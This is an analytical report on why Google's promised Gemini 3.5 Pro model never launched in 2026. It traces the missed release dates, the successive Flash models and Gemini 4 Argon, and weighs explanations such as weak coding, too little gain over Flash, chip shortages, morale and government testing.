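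A 62% forecast should fail 38% of the time, so the miss on 17 July is weak evidence of the traders' skill. The 97% forecast for 31 July is harder to excuse, because anyone who bought at that price risked 97 cents to win three. But all the June and July bets depended on Google more or less keeping its promise, so they failed together and are closer to one mistake than to several.

### From 16 July to the false August date

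On Thursday 16 July, Bloomberg reported that Google was months behind schedule with 3.5 Pro and was still trying to improve it, particularly at coding. This presumably meant an internal schedule, as the public deadline had passed only 16 days earlier. Babu reported for Reuters that shares of Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell nearly 3% after the Bloomberg report. In its reply, Google also mentioned an "upgraded Flash model" among those it was testing.

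Google released the upgraded Flash before 3.5 Pro. On 21 July, it announced three models: Gemini 3.6 Flash, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber. The main model, 3.6 Flash, cost less than 3.5 Flash and used fewer tokens, which addressed the complaints from June. Flash-Lite was a cheaper model for large numbers of simple jobs, for example as a subagent, and Flash Cyber was for computer security.

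Constellation Research's *Google launches new Gemini model trio, teases Gemini 4* (2026) suggested that the biggest news of the day might be the mention of Gemini 4. Google said it had begun work on its next generation with its "most ambitious pre-training run yet". It was still testing 3.5 Pro with partners and would launch it "as soon as it's ready", according to 9to5Google's *What Google has teased about Gemini 4* (2026). That weak commitment was the last public one to the model that anyone has found. Google had already moved its Flash line to 3.6 and started promoting 4, so the name 3.5 Pro would have made the model look dated.

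At about the same time, Alphabet presented its second-quarter results. An analyst asked Pichai how confident he was that Gemini could stay at the frontier, and he replied that he was excited by the progress there. He gave no date for 3.5 Pro.

*The latest AI news we announced in July 2026* (2026), which Google published on 4 August, covers the three Flash models, a music generator and a digital reconstruction of a goal Pelé scored in 1959, but it doesn't mention 3.5 Pro. This is only weak evidence that Google had stopped talking about 3.5 Pro, because a list of launches would naturally leave out a model that hadn't launched.

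A stronger sign came from SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI industry analysis firm, which reported that Google might have shelved 3.5 Pro internally and might promote Gemini 4 early to fill the gap. IT之家 relayed this in an article on 凤凰网 on 11 August. The headline said that Google had shelved the release, but the first sentence said only that it might have. SemiAnalysis also said Google had fallen to eighth among AI laboratories on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines several test results into one score. Meta's Muse Spark 1.2, Grok 4.5 and the best Chinese open models were all ahead.

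IT之家 included no reply from Google. Two days later, Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash and declined to discuss the fate of 3.5 Pro with Axios (*Google updates Gemini with faster Flash model*). The refusal doesn't confirm the report, but three weeks earlier Google had said that the model would launch when it was ready, and it could easily have repeated that if it were still true. Axios thought Google might skip 3.5 Pro and make a "Gemini 4 Pro" its next large model. Google did skip 3.5 Pro, but gave its next large model a different name.

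Some people then expected 3.5 Pro on 23 August, which was even less plausible than 17 July because it was a Sunday. Orrery recorded $23 of trading on one day in August on Polymarket's contract for that date. Google's release notes have no entry for 23 August, and the nearest ones, on 13 and 26 August, are for 3.7 Flash and two speech-to-text models.

### The fourth Flash

Google released Gemini 3.8 Flash on 2 September, its fourth main Flash model in 106 days. Google's website still listed 3.5 Pro as "coming soon" the next day, when Shao wrote about the launch.

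The Flash models had become much better value over the summer. The table gives the prices at which Google launched them.

| Model | General release | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 19 May | $1.50 | $9 |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 21 July | $1.50 | $7.50 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August | $0.75 (introductory) | $3.75 (introductory) |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 2 September | $0.75 (introductory) | $3.75 (introductory) |

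They could also do work that customers would once have given to a Pro model. On DeepSWE, which tests whether a coding agent can turn a short request into a working change to an existing program, 3.8 Flash and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 each passed about 74% of their runs. 3.8 Flash cost an average of $2.36 per task, compared with $11.84 for Opus.

Artificial Analysis found that 3.8 Flash cost about 40% more per task than 3.7 Flash, at the same price per token, because it wrote more and took more steps. Google explained the increase by saying that the model "works harder".

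A version for security work, 3.8 Flash Cyber, scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of finding weaknesses in software, according to SiliconANGLE. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. Google offered 3.8 Flash Cyber only to members of Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program*, which gives governments, healthcare providers, telecommunications companies and similar organisations early access to advanced models so that they can repair their systems before attackers have equally good tools.

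But Google's best model was still a Flash model, and it ranked only tenth on the Artificial Analysis index. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, mocked this on X that week, writing "gemini who?"

### The unveiling of Gemini 4 Argon

Google announced its new flagship model, Gemini 4 Argon, on 30 September. Kavukcuoglu (2026), in *Gemini 4 Argon*, presented it as a model for "real-world coding, enterprise knowledge work and cyber defense" that would be "rolling out soon". Schenck (2026), in *Google pulls back the curtain to tease Gemini 4 Argon*, explained that access began with a small group of testers working on defense against cyberattacks. Subscribers to the expensive Ultra plan would follow once Google was satisfied that the model was robust enough.

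According to *Google unveils long-awaited Gemini 4* (Mills, 2026), Google also put Argon through the US government's voluntary process for checking models before release.

The same day, Bloomberg cited anonymous sources in reporting that some Google employees who had tried the model internally found its performance lacking. Google told Bloomberg that the report was inaccurate. Tulsee Doshi, who heads Gemini products at Google DeepMind, told Axios that many employees were relying on Argon "for their hardest coding and research problems".

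Both accounts could be true, since a company as large as Google can have both enthusiasts and sceptics. Neither account included numbers, and Doshi was promoting the product. Outside tests soon followed and were a better guide.

### General release and test results

Argon became generally available on 13 October. In a second post, also headed *Gemini 4 Argon*, Kavukcuoglu announced access for developers, businesses, scientists and consumers. Developers could use the model through the API, and subscribers to the Pro and Ultra plans could use it in the Gemini app and in AI Mode. Only Ultra subscribers could use it in Antigravity.

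Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) quotes a Reuters report that Google was trying to regain ground "after months of delays". Customers had waited almost eight months for a successor to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google released the new flagship, Gemini 4 Argon, 105 days after the end-of-June deadline for Gemini 3.5 Pro.

Google introduced Argon at $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens. Those prices were due to double after 30 November, according to *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon, a Frontier AI Model* (2026), a Newsroom America article summarizing the release post. Text that a customer had already sent and stored cost 95% less.

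The test results were good but mixed:

- Google reported first place on the Vals Index, which covers work in finance, coding, law and tax.
- On DeepSWE, Argon beat Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, as The News International's *Google launches Gemini 4 Argon as its new frontier model* (2026) reported.
- Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon (high)* gives the model 53 points on the company's index, about twice the median of 26. That put it eighth out of 223 models while the introductory price still applied.

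Eighth place is a respectable result, but not an outstanding one for a model that Google had presented as the "next era of frontier intelligence". It makes the employees' reported disappointment easier to believe but doesn't prove them right, because the index and the Vals Index test different skills, and Google could choose to advertise the ranking that Argon topped.

Google also reported that its engineers who worked with Argon in Antigravity submitted over 35% more agent-written code and had to undo almost a third fewer changes. These engineers may have been the keenest users of agents, so the figures don't isolate the model's contribution. The drop in undone changes is still encouraging, because a careless model would tend to increase them.

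One example is relevant to the July claim about the context window. The Chrome browser team used Argon to separate the central code for handling web pages from an old folder of about six million lines, and finished months of work in weeks. At Google's conversion rates, that folder is 120 to 200 million tokens long. This is far too long for a window of one or two million tokens, so the model must have worked on the folder in pieces.

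### Argon next to the claims about 3.5 Pro

The table sets the rumours about Gemini 3.5 Pro beside the published details of the flagship that customers eventually got.

| | Rumours about Gemini 3.5 Pro | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| Context window | Two million tokens | One million tokens |
| Longest answer | No prominent claim | One million tokens |
| Reasoning | A Deep Think mode | Adjustable effort, including a "high" setting |
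| Launch | 17 July | 30 September for selected testers, 13 October for everyone |
| Price per million tokens, input and output | From $2–3 and $12–18 (Codersera) to $15 and $60 (Tech Times) | $2 and $10, with $4 and $20 planned from December |

Argon is a different model, so its details can't show whether the rumours about 3.5 Pro were true when they first spread. Google could have planned a two-million-token window for 3.5 Pro and dropped it for Argon. Still, anyone who had delayed a project to wait for that window would not have got it.

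Google expanded the output limit instead. Earlier models had stopped at about 64,000 tokens, and Argon could write up to a million. By Google's ratio of tokens to words, that is 600,000 to 800,000 words, longer than *War and Peace*. Output of that length would cost $10 at the introductory price. The higher limit is mainly useful for long tasks, in which an agent may write a great deal of code and reasoning before it finishes.

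Argon's reasoning settings match the July reports less closely. Like the Flash models, Argon lets customers choose how much effort it puts into a problem. This resembles how the reports described Deep Think, but Google has sold Deep Think as a separate, more expensive mode. The Argon entry in Google's release notes describes the model as built for "complex coding, agentic, math, and science tasks" and doesn't mention Deep Think.

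Codersera's price guess was closer to Argon's prices than the Tech Times figures were. Argon's introductory prices were at or below the bottom of Codersera's range, and its planned later prices were slightly above the top. The Tech Times figures were 3 to 7.5 times Argon's prices. Google might have priced 3.5 Pro differently from Argon, but it would have struggled to sell an older model for several times as much.

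After Argon, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon on 28 October and later released Gemini 4 Neon. Carbon did better on long texts. Google had released no new flagship all summer, then released three Gemini 4 models in the autumn.

### Whether Google cancelled 3.5 Pro

No formal cancellation has come to light. When Google unveiled Argon, The News International wrote of "the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro", but Mills wrote more carefully in Axios that the model "never came out". Google could have been clearer about what happened to it. Mills also reported that OpenAI had recently said it was scrapping GPT-6.1 Astra because of security problems, so a leading AI company can announce such a decision and continue operating.

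Google may not have made the decision on a single day. It could have kept the model in testing through August, found that 3.8 Flash was nearly as good, and let Gemini 4 take its place. The "coming soon" label in early September is consistent with this account, but equally consistent with Google not having updated the page.

Gemini 3.5 Pro is effectively cancelled. Google's release notes from 3.5 Flash to Argon have no entry for it, even as a preview. On 8 October, five days before Argon's general release, Google withdrew 3.5 Flash and began redirecting requests for it to 3.6 Flash. Google still uses the 3.5 name for smaller products such as Flash-Lite and the speech models. If Google released 3.5 Pro now, it would accompany a Flash model that customers can no longer select and compete with three of Google's own Gemini 4 models.

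## Why Gemini 3.5 Pro did not appear

Google has never publicly explained why it didn't release Gemini 3.5 Pro. Most of the evidence comes from anonymous employees who talked to reporters in July and August, while Google was still saying the model was in testing. Any explanation has to account for both why Google missed its June deadline and why it never released the model.

### Weak coding

On 16 July, Bloomberg reported that the delay was due to the model's coding, which had fallen short of Google's internal goals. It cited 10 current and former Google employees. In late June, Google had changed Gemini's training data to try to improve its coding, but the results were disappointing.

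The Next Web's *Google's next Gemini Pro is months behind schedule* attributes the claim of disappointing results to just one of the people Bloomberg spoke to. Summaries that mention only the 10 employees make this detail sound better supported than it is. Nobody has published the internal goals or the model's scores.

DeepMind staff gave other reporters similar accounts. Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), in Fortune, cites three DeepMind engineers who blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding. One of them traced the mistake to the summer of 2025, when Google was preoccupied with protecting its search traffic and beating OpenAI at chat. Axios' *Google's slump in AI race driven in part by low morale* (2026) gives much the same explanation from a DeepMind employee who worked on training models. Bloomberg, Fortune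 and Axios cited about 20 anonymous sources in total, but the number of people could be much smaller because some may have talked to more than one outlet.

Some of the evidence is older than the delay, so nobody could have invented it to explain the missed deadline. On 21 April, a month before Google announced the model, Bloomberg's *Google Internal Politics Leave It Playing Catch-Up on AI Coding* (2026) reported that Google's leaders were anxious about falling behind in coding tools. By then, Google had set up a coding "strike team" with the direct involvement of its co-founder Sergey Brin and DeepMind's technology chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, according to a report in The Information that Shao relayed.

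Google has also admitted the weakness. When Alphabet presented its second-quarter results on 22 July, Pichai said the company needed to improve at coding and agentic coding (coding by AI agents). A spokesperson later told Nolan the same. Both were talking about Google's models in general.

Business Insider had guessed in May that Google was holding Pro back to improve its coding by studying how developers used 3.5 Flash in Antigravity. Their behaviour would show which answers were good. For example, a programmer who suddenly stops a task has probably seen something wrong. Google could then use reinforcement learning to reward Pro for the kind of code that people kept. Coding suits this method because a program usually either works or breaks. But Pichai told investors in July that nothing from cloud customers' data or their agents' work "flows back to the models", so Google could only have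 learned this way from other users.

Weak coding explains the missed June date well. It explains less well why the model never came out, since Google could have sold it for other kinds of work. Google also improved its smaller model's coding that summer. Pichai said 3.6 Flash scored more than 10 points higher on a coding test than 3.5 Flash, which was only nine weeks older. Google evidently knew how to improve a Gemini model's coding, so something else must also have held Pro back.

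One rumour suggested that 3.5 Pro was behind its rivals generally. In *Gemini is Cooked but GCP is Cooking*, a SemiAnalysis article, Kan, Brookhart and colleagues (2026) quote a note they sent to clients on 9 July, which cited "industry chatter" that 3.5 Pro was "roughly Opus 4.5 level". Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, so a model of that standard would have been about eight months behind. In mid-August, Zhitong Finance's *Google launches the new version of Gemini Flash* (2026) presented the comparison as SemiAnalysis's own belief and left out the word "chatter".

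### Too little gain over Flash

According to Shao, The Wall Street Journal reported that Google had discarded internal candidates for 3.5 Pro (trained versions it was considering for release) because they didn't improve enough over Flash. If the report is right, Google had at least two working versions of 3.5 Pro but judged none of them good enough to release.

A strong small model makes a larger one harder to sell. Suppose a customer has 1,000 programming tasks. Flash costs $1 per task and completes 700 of them, while Pro costs $4 per task and completes 750. Switching to Pro costs $3,000 more and completes 50 more tasks, at $60 each, which may be no cheaper than paying a programmer. If Pro completed 900 tasks, the extra ones would cost only $15 each.

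A customer might also try Flash first and send only the 300 failures to Pro. That would cost $2,200, compared with $4,000 for using Pro on everything. So even customers who need Pro will buy less of it when Flash is good.

Google also cut the price of Flash, so a new Pro at the old Pro price would have needed a much larger lead over Flash in August than in May. In May, Gemini 3.1 Pro cost a third more per token than 3.5 Flash. By mid-August, it cost about three times as much as 3.7 Flash at its introductory price.

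The Flash models were also easier to improve. They take less computing power to modify, according to people the Journal cited, so several research teams could test different ideas at the same time. Each experiment on Pro needed more chips. A gain Google measured for Pro over 3.5 Flash in June could therefore have disappeared by the time 3.8 Flash came out in September.

However, 3.5 Flash was not very hard to beat in May. The AI commentator Zvi noted in *Gemini 3.5 Flash Looks Good For How Fast It Is* that it scored 55.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, behind 3.1 Pro at 57.2, and was far behind 3.1 Pro on another outside test. A new Pro that only matched 3.1 Pro would have beaten Flash on both. Either the candidates were only slightly better than 3.1 Pro, or Google compared them with Flash on coding and agent work, where Flash was strongest, or it compared them with a later version of Flash.

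Customers disagreed about Flash too. The Next Web reported that Rodrigo Davies, a product manager at the design company Figma, told Bloomberg it hit "a sweet spot of speed and quality" for Figma's assistant. Freddy Vega, who runs the education company Platzi, found it slower and more expensive than the previous Flash and far less capable than competitors' models, and his team had moved to Anthropic. Customers like Platzi would have been the obvious buyers of a better Gemini, but a small improvement over Flash would not have won them back.

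The report that Google discarded candidate models fits the outcome better than poor coding performance alone, because it explains why Google might have stopped trying. But it is weaker evidence, because it omits how many candidates there were, when Google discarded them, and which Flash model they had to beat.

### A new base, or only new data

In early July, the YouTube leakers said that Google had discarded the model's original base and repeated pre-training. Ten days later, Bloomberg reported that Google had changed the training data. These two accounts describe very different amounts of work.

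A base model is the result of pre-training. Developers then train it further to follow instructions, use tools and solve problems. If the model is bad at coding, they can give it better programming examples and exercises at this stage and keep nearly everything it has already learned. To replace the base, they must start again from a network that has learned nothing, then repeat the later training and the safety tests.

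The difference in cost can be huge. A common estimate of the computation for pre-training is:

6 × parameters × tokens of training text

The 6 is there because, for each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters. Suppose a model learned from 15 trillion tokens and its developers add 150 billion tokens of better code. That is 1% as much text, so it takes about 1% as much computation. (Reinforcement learning costs more than this per example, because the model has to write out its attempts.)

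Pre-training the largest Llama 3.1 model took about 31 million chip-hours, or 80 days on 16,000 chips. Google could have used more chips or better ones, but pre-training a new base model for a flagship would still probably have taken weeks or months. At 1% of that compute, training on the extra code would take less than a day.

The dates limit when Google could have restarted:

- If it restarted after the disappointing results of late June, it had at most about three weeks before 17 July. That fits what happened, but it makes nonsense of the leakers' launch date.
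- If it restarted just after the May conference, it had 59 days for pre-training, later training and testing. This is possible but very tight.
- If it restarted before the conference, it had enough time. But then Google already knew about the restart when it promised the model for June, so the restart explains the delay only if the new base took longer than expected or turned out badly.

Li inferred from Bloomberg's dates that development "saw a reset" between the conference and the missed launch. "Reset" could describe either kind of work. Li, Babu and The Next Web all relayed that Google had changed the data, but none mentioned a new base.

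On 21 July, Google announced that it had begun pre-training Gemini 4. The leakers may have heard two weeks earlier that Google was training a new base and assumed that it was for 3.5 Pro, the only forthcoming model whose name they knew. There is no direct evidence for this, but it would explain the claim without assuming a second, secret restart.

Pichai's remarks to investors support a more modest version of the claim. He said that competing at the next frontier would require "much larger base models". Search Engine Journal's *Pichai Says Google Needs Gemini 4 To Compete At The Frontier* (2026) reports that he said Google would need Gemini 4 to do it. If a larger base was necessary, 3.5 Pro's base was presumably too small for later training to fully make up the difference. Google could have reached this conclusion without replacing the base.

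### Too few chips, and a preference for Flash

Google didn't have enough AI chips for everything it wanted to do. In the *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that the company "continue[d] to be supply constrained". Developers and businesses were using about 22 billion tokens a minute on Google's models, up from 16 billion a quarter earlier.

The shortage was not for lack of money. The transcript published by AllMind, a site that covers company results, has these figures for the second quarter:

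| Item | Second quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|
| Google Cloud revenue | $24.8 billion, up 82% in a year |
| Orders that Google Cloud had still to fulfil | $514 billion |
| Capital spending, mostly on computers and data centres | $44.9 billion |
| Free cash flow (cash left after capital spending) | −$5.9 billion |
| Cash and securities at the end of the quarter | $242.5 billion |

Alphabet also raised its planned capital spending for 2026 by $15 billion, to between $195 billion and $205 billion. Its finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, said demand was still growing faster than capacity and that Google would use more of other companies' computers in the third quarter.

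A larger model uses more computation for each token, so every chip that serves Pro could have handled more requests with Flash. Customers were already asking for more than Google could supply, which gave it a commercial reason to favour Flash. Pichai called Flash the company's "workhorse" and said it hit the right balance of performance and cost.

Training uses the same chips. Pichai said that Google was putting a lot of its computing power and effort into Gemini 4. Once that training run had started, another attempt at 3.5 Pro would have taken chips away from it, and the resulting model would have been on sale for only a few months before Gemini 4 came out. This is probably the strongest argument that a chip shortage contributed to the cancellation.

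Google was also selling and renting chips to its rivals. It designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and Kan and colleagues estimate that it will sell Anthropic more than 20% of those it ships between the third quarter of 2026 and the end of 2027. Zhitong Finance reported that some Google researchers resented this because they couldn't get enough computing power for their own projects. Google delivered its first TPU systems to customers' data centres in the second quarter, and only in small numbers, so those sales can't have delayed a model due in June. The chips that Anthropic already rented from Google Cloud are a more plausible cause.

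Because of the shortage, Google's engineers also often ran into limits when they tried to use AI for their own work, according to Bloomberg's sources. This may have slowed their work, but it concerns chips for running models and doesn't show that Google lacked chips to train 3.5 Pro.

Google's leaders have denied putting sales ahead of research. Pichai told investors that the company's first priority in allocating TPUs was developing frontier models. When an analyst asked whether Flash was the right part of the market to be in, he replied that Google wanted the best models at every price, including Pro. In an interview summarised by the Japanese site TechFeed, Kavukcuoglu said that only being at the frontier mattered and admitted that Google's models were "a little bit below" it.

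Kan and colleagues at SemiAnalysis argued the opposite, that Google had chosen the short-term profits of its cloud business over its own AI models. They noted that growth in the use of Gemini by developers and businesses had slowed from 60% in the first quarter to 38% in the second. But a company short of chips can't meet all its demand, so the slowdown doesn't show that customers had lost interest.

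A chip shortage alone also can't explain why Google dropped this particular model. Google was still short of chips when it released three Flash models in July, and it could have limited demand for Pro by charging a high price or offering it only to Ultra subscribers, as it had with Deep Think.

### Organisation and morale

Google Cloud, DeepMind and the Android team were each building their own AI coding tools, and according to Bloomberg's sources this competition slowed progress. Brin wanted the company to move faster, but met resistance from rival groups and from engineers who thought people should still write important code. Android Authority's *Google's next flagship Gemini model reportedly stuck months behind schedule* (2026) adds that several layers of people were involved in preparing each model for release.

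By July, Google was trying to fix this. Kavukcuoglu was bringing the internal coding tools together, and DeepMind had a new coding team under the research engineer Sebastian Borgeaud. The competing tools may have divided the people and computing power available to improve 3.5 Pro, though it is hard to see how they could have directly made the model worse.

On 23 July, Axios reported that low morale was also contributing to the delays, after speaking to half a dozen current and former DeepMind employees. "We're behind," one told the site. Some blamed exhaustion from trying to catch up with competitors. Others were upset about Google's April agreement to let the Pentagon use its technology, which led several employees to resign. An engineer told Nolan about working 60-hour weeks "for quite a long time".

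Two prominent researchers left DeepMind in a single week in June. Noam Shazeer, one of the leaders of the Gemini project, went to OpenAI, and John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for the protein-folding system AlphaFold, went to Anthropic. Shazeer's departure could well have hurt 3.5 Pro. Jumper was best known for scientific work, so his departure is more relevant to DeepMind's ability to keep its staff than to 3.5 Pro. Kan and colleagues also wrote, without giving numbers, that most of Gemini's best reinforcement learning researchers had recently left. That would matter more for coding, since reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to improve it.

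On 5 August, Google changed DeepMind's leadership. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded the laboratory, moved from chief executive to chairman. Kavukcuoglu took over daily operations and now reports directly to Pichai. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left to start a company, along with senior researchers Sanjay Ghemawat, Quoc Le and Oriol Vinyals.

These August changes came too late to have caused the missed dates in June and July, but they may have been partly a response to them. One engineer told Nolan that Google usually reacts to a failing project with "a huge reorg". New leaders often drop unfinished projects, and Kavukcuoglu may have found it easier to abandon 3.5 Pro after the change, although he had already been closely involved in Gemini.

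Google rejects most of this. It told Axios that it had lost a smaller share of its AI staff in the first half of 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that more than 90% of its AI job offers were accepted. It denied that morale was causing shortfalls in its models, or that large numbers of staff were leaving over the Pentagon deal. It also denied to Nolan that power was moving from London to California. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* contains the optimistic messages in which Pichai and Hassabis announced the new roles to staff. Pichai's began by praising the company's "extraordinary progress".

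Google's figures are inconclusive, because a company can lose fewer people overall and still lose the ones a project most needs. Low morale may also have been more a result of the delay than a cause of it, since people become discouraged when their product is late. The same divided organisation had also produced Gemini 3 Pro, which was arguably the best model in the world when it came out in November 2025.

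The columnist Siegler compared 3.5 Pro with Behemoth, the largest of Meta's Llama 4 models, which Meta repeatedly promised but never released. The outcomes were similar, but the comparison doesn't show that the two models failed for the same reason.

### Government testing

In its 16 July statement to Reuters, Google also said, without elaborating, that it was "productively engaged with the U.S. government". According to Android Authority, the discussions concerned model testing and safety standards.

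The US government had recently interfered with two of Google's rivals. On 12 June, it issued an export control order on national security grounds, and Anthropic responded by switching off its most advanced models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, for all users. The government lifted the restrictions in late June, after Anthropic added safeguards. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 at the government's request over concerns about misuse, and released it in the second week of July.

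Google had promised its flagship for the same month that the government forced a competitor's flagship off the market. It would have been reasonable for Google to wait until the rules were clearer, or to show the government its model first. It later put Gemini 4 Argon through the government's voluntary checks.

But no known source says that government testing delayed 3.5 Pro. Babu described the OpenAI and Anthropic cases in the Reuters report that carried Google's statement, but did not connect them to Google's delay. The employees who spoke to reporters blamed coding. Google never mentioned a government delay, though it would have been much less embarrassing than a weak model.

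The rumours about the model's quality also count against this explanation. If 3.5 Pro was about as good as Claude Opus 4.5, customers had been using a model of that standard since November, so the government would have had little reason to hold up another one. Testing might have delayed the release by a few weeks, but it can't easily explain why the model hadn't appeared by September.

### What Google told investors

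Google's clearest opportunity to explain the delay was its results presentation on 22 July. Pichai's prepared remarks include one sentence about the model, "Gemini 3.5 Pro is currently in testing," before moving on to Gemini 4.

Pichai did not mention 3.5 Pro in his answers to two questions about Google's models. Doug Anmuth, an analyst at JPMorgan, asked whether Gemini could remain at the frontier and how Google planned to catch up in coding. Pichai said Google's models were still at the frontier in many respects, acknowledged the weakness in coding, and then discussed Flash and Gemini 4. When Ross Sandler of Barclays asked how Google could release models faster, Pichai promised new ones "almost at a monthly cadence" while the company built Gemini 4.

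*Pichai pushes back on claims Google is losing ground in AI race*, by Sophia and Cai for Reuters, described Pichai's tone as "unusually defensive". Alphabet's shares fell by more than 3% in after-hours trading, even though its cloud business had grown much faster than analysts expected. Investors were also worried about Alphabet's spending, so the fall can't all be due to Gemini.

Google's public position then stayed the same for a few weeks. A spokesperson told Nolan, for an article published on 10 August, that the model was still in testing. On 7 August, Kan and colleagues had stated as fact, without giving a source, that Google had "silently canceled" it.

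Both statements could have been true, since a company can keep testing a model it no longer expects to sell, especially if the tests help with the next one. Pichai's answers in July suggest that Google had already shifted its attention to Gemini 4, but they don't show that it had made a decision.

### How the explanations fit together

Most of these explanations are compatible. Google neglected coding in 2025, so its new Pro was weak at the work customers most wanted. Its engineers tried to fix this in June and failed. Meanwhile, they could improve Flash faster because each experiment needed fewer chips, and the gap between the two models shrank. By late July, Google was training a larger base model for Gemini 4, and another attempt at 3.5 Pro would have used scarce chips on a model it would soon replace.

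Weak coding is the best-supported reason for the missed June date, with evidence from several anonymous accounts, reports from before the deadline, and Google's own admission. The small gain over Flash is the most convincing reason for the decision never to release the model, though the evidence is one newspaper's report. The chip shortage was real, but nobody has shown how much it affected this model. Low morale and internal rivalry probably made the work harder. The restart of pre-training is a rumour, and the idea that government testing caused the delay is a guess based on the timing.

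Google could settle most of this by releasing a few internal documents. The most useful would be dated test scores and running costs for the candidates and each Flash model. If the last candidate clearly beat 3.8 Flash and Google still dropped it, the chip shortage or the approach of Gemini 4 would be the better explanation. If it only barely beat 3.8 Flash, the Journal's account would be right. Training records would show whether Google ever began a second pre-training run for 3.5 Pro, and letters from the government would show whether anyone had asked the company to wait.
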